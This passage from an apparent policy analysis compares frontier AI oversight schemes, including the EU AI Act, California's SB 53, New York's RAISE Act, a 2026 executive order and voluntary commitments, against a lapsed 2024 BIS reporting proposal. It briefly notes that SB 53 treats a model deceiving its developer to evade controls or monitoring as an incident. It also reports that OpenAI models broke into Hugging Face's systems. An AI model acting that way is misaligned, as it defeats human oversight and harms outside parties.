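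These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

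SB 53 has the same threshold as BIS's proposal, 10²⁶ operations, but it specifies that the total includes both the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which BillTrack50 describes as those with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few sales would have far fewer duties, even if it trained a model far above the threshold.

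A large frontier developer has to disclose information in four ways:

- It publishes a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it secures unreleased weights.
- It publishes a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, as the California Legislature's analysis of the bill explains. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that this report must cover the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.
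- It sends the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models.
- It reports critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them.

The summaries about internal use come closest to the quarterly reports BIS proposed. Internal use includes employees having an unreleased model write code or carry out research. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses "another reasonable schedule" and informs the office in writing. The law does not require the office to approve that schedule, so the interval can be longer than three months.

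A summary is also narrower than a BIS questionnaire. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025, text from ETO AGORA) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A developer must summarize its assessments of that risk but need not report the size or dates of a training run. The office might still learn of an unreleased model from a summary, perhaps even during training if employees are already using an early version.

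Suppose that after the example run ends on 30 July, employees start using the model in August and the company releases it on 30 September. If the company's summaries follow the calendar quarters, California's office would get one about two months after training ends, and the public would get the transparency report by the release date. BIS would have known about the run in April, much earlier than California, but might not have received the final test results until 28 November, almost two months after California learned of the model's dangers.

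Incident reports would also arrive faster under California's rules than under BIS's quarterly schedule, which would have left an average wait of about six and a half weeks between an incident and a developer's next answers. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if they discover an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

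But SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and so does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been injured when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if it met the conditions on deception.

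On the default schedule, the first summaries were due around the end of March 2026. There is no public information about how these filings went. Developers submit the summaries confidentially, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, according to the digest published by GovBuddy. From 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymized information about incidents, which may give outsiders a first indication of how many companies filed.

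California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. BIS's survey regulations cap fines at $10,000 but also allow a prison sentence. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to let employees report dangers anonymously within the company. Several commenters had asked BIS for a channel that would let employees report to the government instead.

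### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The amended act relies on disclosure, whereas the legislators' earlier version would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

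Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report an incident to New York within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. A company that must also report the incident to California will have to tell New York up to 12 days before its California deadline. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and the state's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

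Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable case for making developers explain their safety practices, but it does not address whether a government should know about a model before training ends, which was the main form of transparency BIS wanted.

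### The voluntary federal framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to lead work on a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

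The same agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" is covered. The developer can then give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

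The framework differs from BIS's proposal mainly in its trigger, a performance threshold of the kind Omaar had wanted. Such a threshold can't reveal a training run that has not begun, though officials could examine an early checkpoint if a developer offered one. The trigger also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

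Commerce has a smaller role than it had under Biden. Trump included the department only as a body to consult, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and did not mention BIS. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the department's AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, access to major new models before and after release. These agreements are voluntary and cover models that developers are ready to have tested, so they do not amount to notice of a planned training run.

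On 3 August, an official told reporters the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the government would not publish the framework and had classified its benchmarks and thresholds. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August, more than ten companies discussed the framework with officials at the White House. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, wrote that it was unclear whether the text was finished, because the participants were still considering another meeting.

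Trump's advisers also told the companies that, for now, the government would not test models with published weights. This is a large exception, because a developer cannot take the weights back if someone later finds that the model has a dangerous ability.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*. By then, the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies, which Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, along with criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part. Outsiders therefore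 can't tell how many models the government has examined or how early it saw them.

It is also debatable how voluntary the arrangement is. In mid-June, according to 高, BIS used its export control powers to make Anthropic take offline two of its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. At the end of the month, the government had OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners whom officials had individually approved. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the result a system of "soft compliance". In her view, a company has no real room to refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its criteria and its grounds for restricting Anthropic's models.

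These interventions show that officials can get a leading developer to cooperate without a reporting rule. But they concerned existing models from companies the government already knew well. Such pressure is less useful for finding a training run that officials have not heard about.

### The September commitments

In September 2026, the White House obtained another set of promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The four-point plan emphasizes independent audits and internal controls.

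A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force is following up on it. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The group's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting.

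Under the reporting system, companies would report only after certain events, as several commenters had wanted in 2024. These might include incidents that do not meet California's definition, but a company whose training run goes smoothly would have nothing to report.

In early December, the six companies accepted dates for their promises, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and none of the dates applies to the auditors' work. An auditor could see far more of a training run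 than BIS would have seen in an email, but the published commitments do not require the auditor to tell the government what it sees.

### Bills in Congress and the future of the state laws

Congress has not made any of this mandatory. The Great American AI Act, a House draft of 4 June 2026, would require audits of frontier developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also override state laws on AI development for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Although the draft had sponsors from both parties, House Democrats rejected it within hours.

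Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's summary, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. The duties would depend on the developer's size. The summary does not mention notice of planned training runs or reports on clusters. So even if the bill passes, it may not require the information that BIS would have received first.

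The bill's sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, so the bill could displace parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Developers disagree about overriding state laws. According to 高, OpenAI hopes that California, New York, Illinois and other states will pass similar laws and that Congress will then adopt what they share as a national standard. Anthropic wants mandatory testing and opposes overriding the state laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong.

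Trump has also tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome and proposed using federal funding to pressure states. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes the June 2026 order as building on that one. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers still have to comply with SB 53. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, and a developer could then meet the state's requirement by following those.

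### How the schemes compare with the proposed rule

The last column shows when an authority would normally first learn about a training run.

| Scheme | Trigger | Timing and recipient | Legal force | Stage of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal of 2024 | Run above 10²⁶ operations, or a large cluster | Four dates a year, to BIS | Never in force | Before, if the company plans early; otherwise usually under way |
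| EU AI Act | General-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations in total | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or knowing that the model will, to the Commission | Binding, with fines | Before or under way; afterwards only for runs near the threshold |
| California's SB 53 | Release, internal-use assessment or incident, for models above 10²⁶ operations | By release, to the public; every three months by default and within 15 days of an incident, to the Office of Emergency Services | Binding, with civil penalties | Usually afterwards |
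| New York's RAISE Act | Safety protocols and incidents at large developers | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred, to the state | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Usually afterwards |
| Executive Order 14409 framework | Advanced cyber abilities, with a classified threshold | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, to federal agencies | Voluntary | Usually afterwards; under way if the developer asks early |
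| Agreements with Commerce's AI center | Major new model | Before and after release, to Commerce | Voluntary | Usually afterwards |
| September 2026 commitments and planned warning system | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems | Not yet settled, to the federal government | Voluntary | Any stage, but only if something goes wrong |
| FRONTIER Act | Incidents, audits and assessments at frontier developers | Depends on the final text | Bill only | Probably afterwards |

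### What has no successor

None of these schemes replaces the duty to report computing clusters. The European Commission can ask how much computation went into a model, but a company that only owns the machines does not have to declare them. Outsiders can estimate the size of the biggest sites, as Epoch AI did for Colossus 2, but they have much more trouble finding out who is using a site and for what. A federal agency that wanted a complete list of large American clusters would have to survey the owners or rely on what they chose to disclose.

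The proposed requirement to report planned training runs has no US successor either. The EU's notification requirement covers some of these runs, so an American company may have to tell the European Commission about a run that it need not report to the US government. The Commission learns only that a model will cross the threshold, and doesn't receive the regular six-month forecasts that BIS would have received. In the United States, companies decide whether to disclose their plans. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, chose to announce that the company had postponed its next pre-training run.

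BIS also applied its threshold to "any AI model". The EU requires notice only for general-purpose models, and SB 53 covers only foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses. A specialized weather or biology model could be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations without triggering either law. The separate survey that BIS promised for models trained on biological data has no known successor.

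Current reporting duties cover only part of what BIS would have asked about model weights. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, though they may leave out details that would endanger their security. They do not have to state who owns or holds a particular model's weights, which BIS would have asked.

Existing duties replace the proposal's red-team reporting better than any other part of it. Under California's SB 53, a large developer has to publish a summary of its red-team results by the time it releases the model, while BIS might often have received the results only after release. But the developer decides how to summarize them, and California has no equivalent of BIS's power to demand clarification. The European Commission has a similar power.

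No current scheme has an equivalent of the quarterly affirmations that BIS proposed. A developer that does not notify the Commission may believe that the law does not apply to a model it keeps internal.
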